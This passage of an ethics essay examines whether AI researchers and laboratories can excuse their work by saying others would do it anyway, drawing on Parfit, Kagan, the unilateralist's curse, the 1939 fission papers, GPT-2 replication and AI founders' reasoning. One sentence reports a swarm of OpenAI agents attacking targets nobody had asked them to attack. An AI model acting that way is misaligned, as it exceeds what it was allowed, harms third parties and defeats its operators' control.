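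Under Parfit's rule for the two gunmen, the people who together do the harm are the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers.

Parfit's rule gives strange results for AI. In the earlier hiring example, two hundred people apply for one engineering job, and any of them would do it about as well. The job stays empty only if all two hundred refuse, so the group that together brings about the work includes 199 people who never worked at the laboratory. And if a model depends on a chip designer whom nobody could replace, the smallest group is the designer alone. The rule then excludes the people who trained the model, as counting only marginal effects did.

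One could repair the rule by counting only people who do the harmful work and who would make a difference if they all left together. That seems closer to what people mean when they call a frontier laboratory's staff jointly responsible. The laboratory could not replace a few hundred engineers within a week, even if it could replace any one of them. But this version still requires a judgement about who counts as doing the work.

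Parfit also noticed that a group can be too large. Suppose a thousand people have filled a cart with a thousand pints of water for wounded men, and you arrive with another pint. Adding yours would only make a pint overflow, so Parfit says that you have no moral reason to add it. A defender of the thousand-and-first AI researcher could argue that if an extra pint deserves no credit, joining a laboratory that would have been fully staffed anyway should deserve no blame. The case of the two gunmen counts against this symmetry, because the second bullet was also unnecessary, and few people would excuse either man. The gunmen may differ from the water carrier because each meant to kill. Most AI researchers intend no harm, so their case falls somewhere between the two.

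### A small chance of a large harm

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks consequentialists can condemn such acts without appealing to groups. Kagan rejects assigning each member a share of the group's harm, arguing that belonging to a harmful group does not show that one's own act had any effect. Appealing to the group's duties raises another difficulty, since a person is only a member of the group and may have individual duties that conflict with the group's.

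His main example is supermarket chickens. He assumes that a chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the pleasure of eating it. A butcher orders another crate of 25 only when about 25 chickens have sold, so a single purchase will probably change nothing. But it has about a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that condemns 25 more chickens, so its expected harm is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes an order proportionally less likely and proportionally bigger. In general, if n people's acts together cause a harm B and a good g, and each act is equally likely to trigger the harm, each has an expected effect of (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good.

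Parfit had made a related point about safety engineering. If a reactor had many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million chance would be making a terrible mistake. The large number of parts and days roughly offsets the small chance of each failure.

Imperceptible harms are harder for Kagan to handle because they have no trigger, and he denies that such harms exist. A victim says he is not in pain when no switches have been turned, and says he is when a thousand have. His answer must therefore change at some switch, and Kagan argues that he must feel a difference there. The torturers are therefore in the same position as the chicken buyers, since any of them might turn that switch.

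In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that a change in the victim's answer need not show a change in how he feels. "In pain" has no sharp boundary, and a person near the borderline might answer differently about two states that feel the same. If so, many acts can together produce a harm without any of them being a trigger, and Kagan's calculation does not apply to such harms. Her wider complaint is that morality then seems to offer no guidance in many cases where it should, which she calls the problem of collective harm.

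*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a reply to her on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, defends the consequentialist answer. It argues that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many of the contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger a large one. The expected effect is much the same either way.

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Parfit and Kagan, among others, that the expected effect of one act can be far smaller than the average effect of all of them. The chance that a purchase triggers a change equals one over the size of the crate only if the buyer has no idea how close sales are to the threshold. Real suppliers keep spare stock and tolerate waste. If sales rarely come near the level at which a farm would change its plans, one more purchase has almost no chance of mattering, and the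 size of the possible change doesn't make up for that.

Kagan accepts that a consequentialist cannot object to buying a chicken if the buyer knows the purchase will do no harm, leaving aside any effect on other shoppers. In his example, a caller proves to the buyer that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. The buyer then knows that his will be the 67th and that the butcher will order two crates either way. Someone who makes the replaceability argument claims to know, with similar certainty, that their own work makes no difference, but people who work on AI seldom have such evidence.

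### One more AI researcher

Suppose a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year, in equal shares, so that each researcher's share is about nine hours. If the company releases models once a quarter, nine hours will usually not change the release date. But there is about a 1 in 250 chance that, without those nine hours, the system would miss a release and come out three months later. On average, each researcher still brings the release forward by about nine hours.

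Suppose also that an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Nine extra hours would then cut it by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent an expected 80,000 deaths. The table shows how this figure falls if others would have done part of her work anyway.

| Share of her work that others would have done | Average speed-up | Expected deaths |
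|---|---|---|
| None | 9 hours | 80,000 |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 8,000 |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 800 |
| All of it | None | 0 |

On these figures, someone who is 99% replaceable is still responsible for a large expected harm, even though she has a very good excuse by ordinary standards. Replaceability is a complete excuse only in the last row, and nobody can estimate absorption precisely enough to distinguish the bottom two rows.

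The same multiplication also applies to everything else she does. If she has even a one in 100,000 chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause the catastrophe, that cancels the entire top row. A person who expects AI to cure diseases could produce an equally large figure in favour of joining. Kagan's method therefore shows that a small difference can matter, but whether the total is positive or negative depends on estimates that nobody can check.

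Budolfson's objection applies wherever something other than research sets the pace. Say the company cannot train the new system until a data centre opens in October, and the research will be ready by July. Nine hours saved in the spring will then almost certainly just lengthen the wait, and the chance of catching an earlier release is close to zero instead of 1 in 250. If research is holding the project up, the table's figures still apply. The bottleneck will vary between laboratories and from year to year, and an outsider deciding whether to apply would find it hard to know what it is. Her ignorance helps Kagan, whose calculation requires that she not know where the threshold is, but only if she has no general reason to think it is far away.

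Nefsky's doubts about imperceptible pain matter less here, because nine hours is a definite amount of time whether or not anybody notices it. Her positive view matters more. She thinks an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as it might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A slowdown in AI might well fail because too few people refuse to work on it, so on her account an engineer could have a reason to refuse even if the runner-up for her job would take it immediately. The account would also explain why there is no reason to add a pint to a full water cart, since the wounded men can't go short for lack of a pint that won't fit. But it is unclear how much such a reason weighs. If the engineer would do some definite good inside the company, she has to compare that benefit, which depends on her, with a contribution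 to an outcome that doesn't, and the account gives no common scale.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Many people would object to the weapons scientist more simply, by asking what would happen if everyone took the job. Kagan sets this test aside because an act can fail it without having any bad results. Glover thinks it turns into the question it was meant to replace. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the test is fair only if it describes the act fully. In the scientist's case, the question is then what would happen if every qualified biologist who received such an offer accepted it in circumstances where someone equally qualified would otherwise have accepted. Not much would change, just as the scientist said.

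The AI case differs in that the others' decisions may depend on the same rule. Of the ten firms imagined earlier, seven build only because they expect the rest to. Their rule is "build if the others will build anyway". If all seven follow it, either all of them build or none does. Asking what would happen if everyone followed the rule therefore doesn't settle whether it is a bad one. To get from one outcome to the other, the seven need more than a test that each applies privately.

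A related complaint is that leaving restraint to others is unfair. Glover discusses Lyons's comparison with pushing a car uphill. If one man stops pushing, the rest have to push harder, but when one person doesn't vote, the other voters don't have to do more. The Pomona notes reply that unfairness may be bad whether or not it burdens anybody. Either way, the complaint depends on others showing restraint that the person exploits. It would apply to a laboratory that raced ahead while others kept to a pause, but hardly at all where nobody is holding back.

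### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a way of reasoning, which he called superrationality, that would let people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. If all the players are equally rational and know it, he argued, they will reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. Everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting, so each should cooperate.

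He tried it on twenty friends, chosen because he thought they would reason well. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all nineteen of their pairings with the others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

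Decision theorists have developed the idea into more general theories of choice. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act I would be most pleased to learn I had done, so if my restraint is a sign that people like me are also restraining themselves, that counts in its favour. Functional decision theorists, following a 2017 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, ask what would happen if my current reasoning led to this choice wherever anyone used it. Causal decision theorists count only what the act itself causes.

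Leslie (1991) illustrates the disagreement by imagining a universe in two matching halves, in which his exact double does whatever he does. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. Leslie grants that he doesn't cause the double's throw, since each man acts from his own fear or wishes. But he asks why anyone should deny that he controls what the double does, if he can have a second stone thrown whenever he likes.

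In the example of ten laboratories with equal chances of success, suppose one of the seven conditional firms is thinking of leaving and believes there is a 10% chance that the other six will leave together whatever it does. If rivals take over none of the work, its own departure delays the dangerous capability by an average of 4.4 months. Now suppose the firm treats its own decision as evidence about the other six, because they have the same information and face the same choice, and that leaving would raise its estimate to 20%. An evidential decision theorist would then credit its departure with a delay of 9.7 months. A causal decision theorist would still credit it with 4.4, because the rest of the delay reflects what the firm has learned about the other six and is not caused by its departure.

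A well-known case favours the causal side. In it, smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Refusing a cigarette is a sign that one lacks the gene, but it protects nobody. Similarly, if a fall in investment leads an engineer and hundreds of others to leave the AI industry, her leaving is a sign of the slowdown but does almost nothing to cause it. Functional decision theorists agree about the cigarette, because the gene isn't reasoning about what to do. They would count other people's choices as tied to one's own only where the same reasoning produces both.

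That condition is hard to meet. If most of the engineer's fellow applicants simply want the salary, her refusal on principle is little evidence of what they will do. Hofstadter's friends were about as like-minded a group as anyone could hope for, and they split fourteen to six. People who accept the replaceability argument are more likely to meet the condition, since they all follow the same few steps, but her reasoning is tied at most to theirs.

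She may not need an unusual decision theory anyway. If her refusal is public and others copy it, she has caused them to refuse, and that counts even under causal decision theory. The correlation between her choice and theirs adds a further reason only when the choices are simultaneous or secret.

Acting as if others will follow can also go badly when they do not. In Glover's example, a state in a nuclear stand-off decides that it would be good if every state disarmed, disarms alone and is destroyed. Whiff takes the same kind of risk if he pushes his button without good reason to think that Poof will push too. A single engineer who refuses a job risks much less. If others take it anyway, the loss from her refusal is the good she would have done there minus the good she does elsewhere.

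## The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several actors, such as laboratories or governments, can do something alone, the one that most overestimates its value tends to do it. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous system, all ten would have to refuse to prevent its release. The same selection occurs when an engineer refuses a job, which usually goes to someone who worries less about it.

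*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the problem its name. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin need not have been greedier than his neighbours, since it took only one person who thought the rabbits were a good idea.

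### One mistake is enough

In the model behind the curse, every actor wants what is best for everyone, but nobody knows the act's true value. Each actor estimates that value and acts only if they expect the act to do more good than harm. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of everyone else's.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor will go ahead only if its error is above +1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

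None of these actors is biased, and as the group grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that an auction's winner may have overpaid, since everyone else who might have bid valued the item at less.

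The curse is weaker when the harm is large compared with the errors in the actors' estimates. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead falls to 21%, and at −3 it is about 1%. This is little reassurance about AI, because although the harm may be enormous, informed people's estimates also vary enormously, from the end of most diseases to the end of humanity.

### Error without rivalry

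Unlike a race, the unilateralist's curse requires only independent errors, not rivalry, because the actors in the model don't care who does the act. If two well-meaning laboratories disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, sharing all of it would end their disagreement, whereas two laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma would still race.

Real laboratories can have both problems. Rendall and colleagues, who mostly write about the dangers of racing, add that the least cautious actor may decide whether superintelligence gets built. The replaceability argument makes the curse worse. Suppose ten laboratories can each take an action with a true value of −1, and the harm happens only once, however many of them take it. On average, one or two will judge the action to be good. Another laboratory correctly judges it harmful, but can work out that at least one of the other nine has a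 79% chance of going ahead. Its own act would add harm only in the remaining 21% of cases, so it counts the harm as 0.21 instead of 1. Any separate benefit worth more than 0.21, such as money for safety research, is then enough to persuade it to go ahead.

If every laboratory that judges the act harmful reasons like this, all ten go ahead, and the 18% chance that nobody would act disappears. The third laboratory correctly forecast a 79% chance that at least one other would sincerely approve. But its reasoning fails in the remaining 21% of cases, where its choice matters, because all nine others have also concluded that the act is harmful. If the harm grows with the number of laboratories involved, having ten act instead of one or two also makes it worse.

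### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each go ahead alone. Each should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often if everyone followed the principle. The paper describes three ways of following it.

The simplest remedy is to pool evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This can fail if the actors don't know who the others are, or if they still disagree after hearing everything. Sometimes sharing information is the act in dispute, as when a scientist wonders whether to reveal a dangerous discovery.

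Actors who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. An actor inclined to go ahead should assume that everyone else has decided against it, because its choice matters only in that case, and consider how that should change its own estimate. Under the replaceability argument, the actor instead assumes that somebody else is about to act. In the paper's example, where true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should require about 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody mistakenly acts from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that somebody acts falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

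The third way is to leave the decision to the group while keeping one's own opinion, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors can obey existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each can ask how one would probably go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards acting, because it replaces the most optimistic judgement with an ordinary one. Scientists have waited for a group decision before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

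The table gives the chance that five actors will do something with a true value of −1. The middle column assumes that half the variance of each actor's error comes from a mistake they all share.

| How the group decides | Independent errors | Errors half shared | Errors wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
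| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Everyone averages their estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

### What the remedies can get wrong

The last column of the table shows the case in which all five actors make the same errors. The curse disappears, because five actors who always agree are no more likely to act than one, but voting and averaging no longer help either. AI laboratories probably fall somewhere in the middle. They hire from one another, read the same research and stand to gain from the same conclusion. If they all lean towards optimism for these reasons, a vote among them will too.

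Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot do a thing only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never learned how, so a vote among those who can do it leaves them out. This seems a serious problem for AI, since someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build is unlikely to own a laboratory that can build one. A reluctant laboratory that imagines a vote among the leading laboratories might even conclude that it should go ahead, if it expects most of the others to be in favour. The paper leaves open whether everyone the act would affect should get a vote, and whether a nation should get one on a risky project that it means to continue whatever the result.

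Deference can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Mavericks have often been responsible for what people later called progress, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the original paper's concession that it is not clear that following the principle throughout history would have made things better.

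The paper offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. A wider vote that included the public might have favored Ellsberg's leak. And if past societies were far too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, but it wouldn't follow that the same push is useful now. In the paper's view, scientists today, who win prizes for being first, need less encouragement to act alone. That is plausible for AI researchers as a group, but less so for an employee deciding whether to reveal her company's safety failures, because she may lose her job for it.

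The curse can just as easily apply to people who leak information. A secret lasts only if everyone who knows it stays silent, so the more people know it, the more likely one of them will decide that the public should too. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the Progressive, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

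When an action needs everyone's agreement, the curse makes it too likely to be blocked. The paper's example comes from Norse myth, in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything wept for him, but one giantess refused. Its modern example is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Suppose ten laboratories are considering a pause with a true value of +1, which will happen only if all ten approve. With the same errors as before, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will judge the pause harmful and stop it. People who worry that one reckless laboratory can start a disaster should therefore be just as worried that one mistaken laboratory can prevent a pause.

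### The neutron papers of 1939

In January 1939 physicists in America heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted any such result kept from Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the French work. He told Joliot that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided to.

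According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, the French waited for weeks and no cable came. In mid-March they reported in Nature that splitting uranium releases neutrons. A group at Columbia University that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing and sent its papers to the Physical Review. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay printing them. Fermi thought secrecy was against the morals of science but gave way because he was outvoted two to one. When he learned of the French paper, he concluded there was no longer anything to hide.

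Szilard's group kept trying. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that scientists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, while the journals held off printing them. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and a rival American group in Washington promised to cooperate. The French cabled back on about 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because a news service had already reported the Washington group's findings. On 22 April Nature published their estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

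The French had several reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away and that a power reactor was closer. They also doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and thought they might lose credit and funding if others published first. In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, Joliot supported the idea of an agreement but said it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

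The curse fits part of this story. The French made an honest misjudgement about how soon anyone could build a bomb, and their decision was enough to override everyone else's. But they also wanted to be first, which is a racing motive, and they made a version of the replaceability argument when they said the news was already out. They were mistaken, because the Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French also assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

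Something similar happened in New York. After the French refusal, the head of Columbia's physics department, George Pegram, had to decide whether his own group should publish. Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, describe what tipped the decision. A colleague had visited Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew the results, so there seemed to be no point in hiding them. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. (The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that Joliot refused apparently because of a letter in the Physical Review, sent in before all the Americans had joined.)

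The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments on uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. It is harder to say whether publication did harm on balance, since it helped start both the British and German programmes, and the German one never produced a bomb.

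Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard this time. Later that year German scientists mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart says that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if the American figure had been public. Fermi could easily have argued that someone else was bound to publish it, but he would have been wrong. Secrecy also had a drawback, because the gap it left in the journals alerted Flyorov in the Soviet Union.

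By the summer of 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, had persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones but promised their authors eventual publication with the original dates, which addressed the worry about credit that had helped defeat the earlier plan. Scientists ran the system without government involvement, and they set it up after German troops had overrun France.

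### Two graduate students and GPT-2

Sempere's invented case of ten people copying GPT-2 has a real counterpart. In 2019 OpenAI released this language model in stages, starting with the smaller versions. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared misuse. After the 774-million-parameter version came out, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own copy of the largest and released it publicly.

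Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* why they released their copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, but two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They therefore thought "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. They also argued that releasing such models would help people defend themselves, because the models were the best available tool for detecting text that other models had written. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* adds that they wanted to show that this work did not require an elite laboratory.

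This is the replaceability argument with a claim of further benefit added, and the students had better evidence for it than most people who use it. Their own success showed that the model was easy to copy, though not that others would publish their copies, which depends on what each of them thinks of publication. Under the unilateralist's curse, that gap hardly matters. If dozens of people can copy something and each decides independently whether to release it, someone will almost certainly release it, whether or not it is a good idea. The fact that many people could have released the model therefore supports the students' forecast that someone would, but it is also the reason to be suspicious of the judgement of whoever does it first.

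At least one other person, ConnorJL, copied the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training it in about a week on Google's specialised chips. In *Addendum*, he admitted that his version performed significantly worse than OpenAI's and asked anyone who thought he was wrong to give him an argument that might change his mind. Asking for such arguments is a way of pooling evidence, which Bostrom and colleagues recommend first. The Brown students also tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers, though only to clarify technical details, and got no useful answer.

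OpenAI released its own full model that November, according to a post by codelion. These accounts don't show that the students' release caused this, and OpenAI had planned to release the model in stages anyway. Copying then became far cheaper, and by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to *28th May 2024* (Willison, 2024). If the students made such models publicly available sooner, it was probably by a matter of months.

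The curse also leaves open whether OpenAI or the students judged the danger correctly. When many people are able to act, a harmful act becomes more likely, but so does a good one, because one bold person can make up for the caution of the rest. Jack Clark, who worked on OpenAI's policy during the episode, said of it in 2024 that justifying action now by imagined risks is a big problem when their severity is so hard to predict (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*).

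## Laboratories that build because others would build worse

The students who copied GPT-2 argued that many other people could have done the same. AI companies often go further, arguing that others would build dangerous systems anyway, with less care. George's colleague made a similar argument about the zealous young chemist who would otherwise get the weapons job. If the companies are right, a careful company that drops out makes the outcome worse, so it may even have a duty to stay. But their claim needs more evidence than the plain replaceability argument, because it also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals.

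### OpenAI against Google, Anthropic against OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that would hire many of the 50 or so best researchers and hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. The project became OpenAI that December. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, which collects emails from the two men's court case.

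Altman did not explain in his email what Google would do wrong or how long Google would take. Musk's stated reason is that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They later used the same reasoning against Musk, telling him that it would be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which he could become a dictator.

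The founders did plan safeguards. In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and suggested that five people decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. In November, in an email that OpenAI has published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But he also advised waiting to release a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

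OpenAI's founders also expected to compete. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he wanted to announce $1 billion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk ended up giving under $45 million, while everyone else together gave over $90 million. A safer alternative to Google had to be big enough to matter, and a laboratory of that size would probably speed up the field.

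Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that OpenAI had at first claimed it would build the technology the right way, but his group did not feel the company's leaders were "taking these things seriously". Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started a competitor.

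These foundings matter for the circularity objection. Amodei said in the same talk that until recently only three, four or perhaps five companies could produce frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of them, and the founders of each had pointed to a less careful rival as a reason to enter. So a large share of the "others" who would build AI anyway had entered partly because of this argument. But Google needed no such reason, and the founders had other motives. A reader of the email collection guessed that Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing themselves. If so, the argument played a smaller part in creating these companies, but it is also a less believable justification for them.

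### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for building the most advanced models instead of studying smaller ones. The problems that worry the company most may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

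These reasons for a safety laboratory to have frontier models would apply even if no rival were careless. Anthropic admitted that they create a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers with outdated systems. It said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, to limit the harm. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and started deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

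Three years later Amodei put more weight on what others would do. His remark that others would build it "nearly as fast" comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he added that authoritarian countries would carry on if every company in the democracies stopped. He therefore called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable", though he saw room to slow slightly if chip export controls held the autocracies back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was in effect affirming his commitment to racing.

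Eight months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This is consistent with his claim that one company cannot slow the field alone, since most of his plan relies on companies and governments acting together. But it suggests that a judgement about what is politically possible can go out of date within a year. Public statements by the head of a leading laboratory can help change what is possible.

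### The race to the top

In the same essay, Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, and so get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how the competition is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and candidates who care about it choose Anthropic over other employers. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety methods Anthropic publishes.

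He adds that the phrase describes a strategy to change how everyone builds AI, rather than an attempt to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The strategy could therefore succeed even if Anthropic never came first. But Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years, but that its record still supports the strategy.

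A company cannot easily gain influence over AI development without accelerating it. A laboratory attracts the best candidates partly by offering good pay and the chance to work on the best models, and it gets both by competing. In 2023 Anthropic said its early restraint was meant to avoid pushing the public frontier. By November 2026 Amodei was writing about giving up chunks of Anthropic's "commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, which implies that the company had gained a lead by then.

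Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and that it draws other companies into both. He thinks its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", so he considers the trade a bad one. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, which implies that a company could run it from second place. He likes the recruitment story but doubts it a little, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think the company values.

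Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei has objected to pausing because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because it can be built safely. Only the first objection depends on what others would do. If the other two are enough to reject a pause, as Mowshowitz suspects Amodei believes, Anthropic does not need the claim that others would build worse. Its defense would be that developing AI is good, and critics would have to answer that instead.

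### Safer than whom?

Anthropic has written that it broadly expects to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI". If several laboratories each believe that they are the safest, at most one of them is right. Each should therefore be less confident, but this does not refute every laboratory's case for building, because a laboratory can do good by staying in the field even if it is not the safest.

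In this constructed example, five laboratories are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if A is first, 15% for B, 20% for C, 25% for D and 30% for E, so the overall risk is 20%. If one laboratory left and the other four were still equally likely to be first, the risk would rise to 22.5% without A or 21.25% without B, stay the same without C, and fall without D or E. A and B are therefore right to think that their participation lowers the risk, though B is not the safest. D and E may believe this of themselves just as sincerely, but they would be wrong.

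The unilateralist's curse also applies to founders' beliefs about their own carefulness. Suppose ten groups are considering starting a laboratory. All are exactly as careful as the existing laboratories, but each judges itself with some error and goes ahead only if that error makes it look better than them by at least one standard deviation. As in the earlier example of ten laboratories, at least one group will probably go ahead. The people who found a laboratory because they distrust the others are therefore likely to be the ones who most overrate themselves.

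Founding another laboratory shortens the time left to prepare, and even a founder who really is more careful must count that harm against the benefit. In the first-arrival model used earlier, a tenth laboratory cuts the average wait from 2.22 years to 2. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if any of the other nine is first, and 10% if the newcomer is. The newcomer comes first one time in ten, so it lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the world loses a little under three months of preparation. The newcomer does net good only if an extra year of preparation would cut the risk by less than 4.5 percentage points.

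The newcomer's size does not affect this threshold. If it were three times as productive as each rival, it would be first a quarter of the time and would lower the risk by 2.5 points, but it would bring the date forward by 6.7 months, so the threshold would still be 4.5 points a year. The threshold does depend on the number of rivals. A newcomer with one rival cuts the risk from 20% to 15% but halves the wait from 20 years to 10, so it does net good only if an extra year is worth less than half a point.

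Critics say OpenAI entered when DeepMind had no real competition. If so, it needed a stronger justification than Anthropic did five years later. Each new laboratory also makes the next one easier to justify, if the next founders think the newcomer is no more careful than the rest. Amodei's group came to a similar view of OpenAI. Each founder in a series could therefore calculate correctly, and together they could still bring advanced AI forward by many years.

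The benefit of being careful also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic's 2023 statement distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The table uses hypothetical figures for each scenario and again assumes nine rivals.

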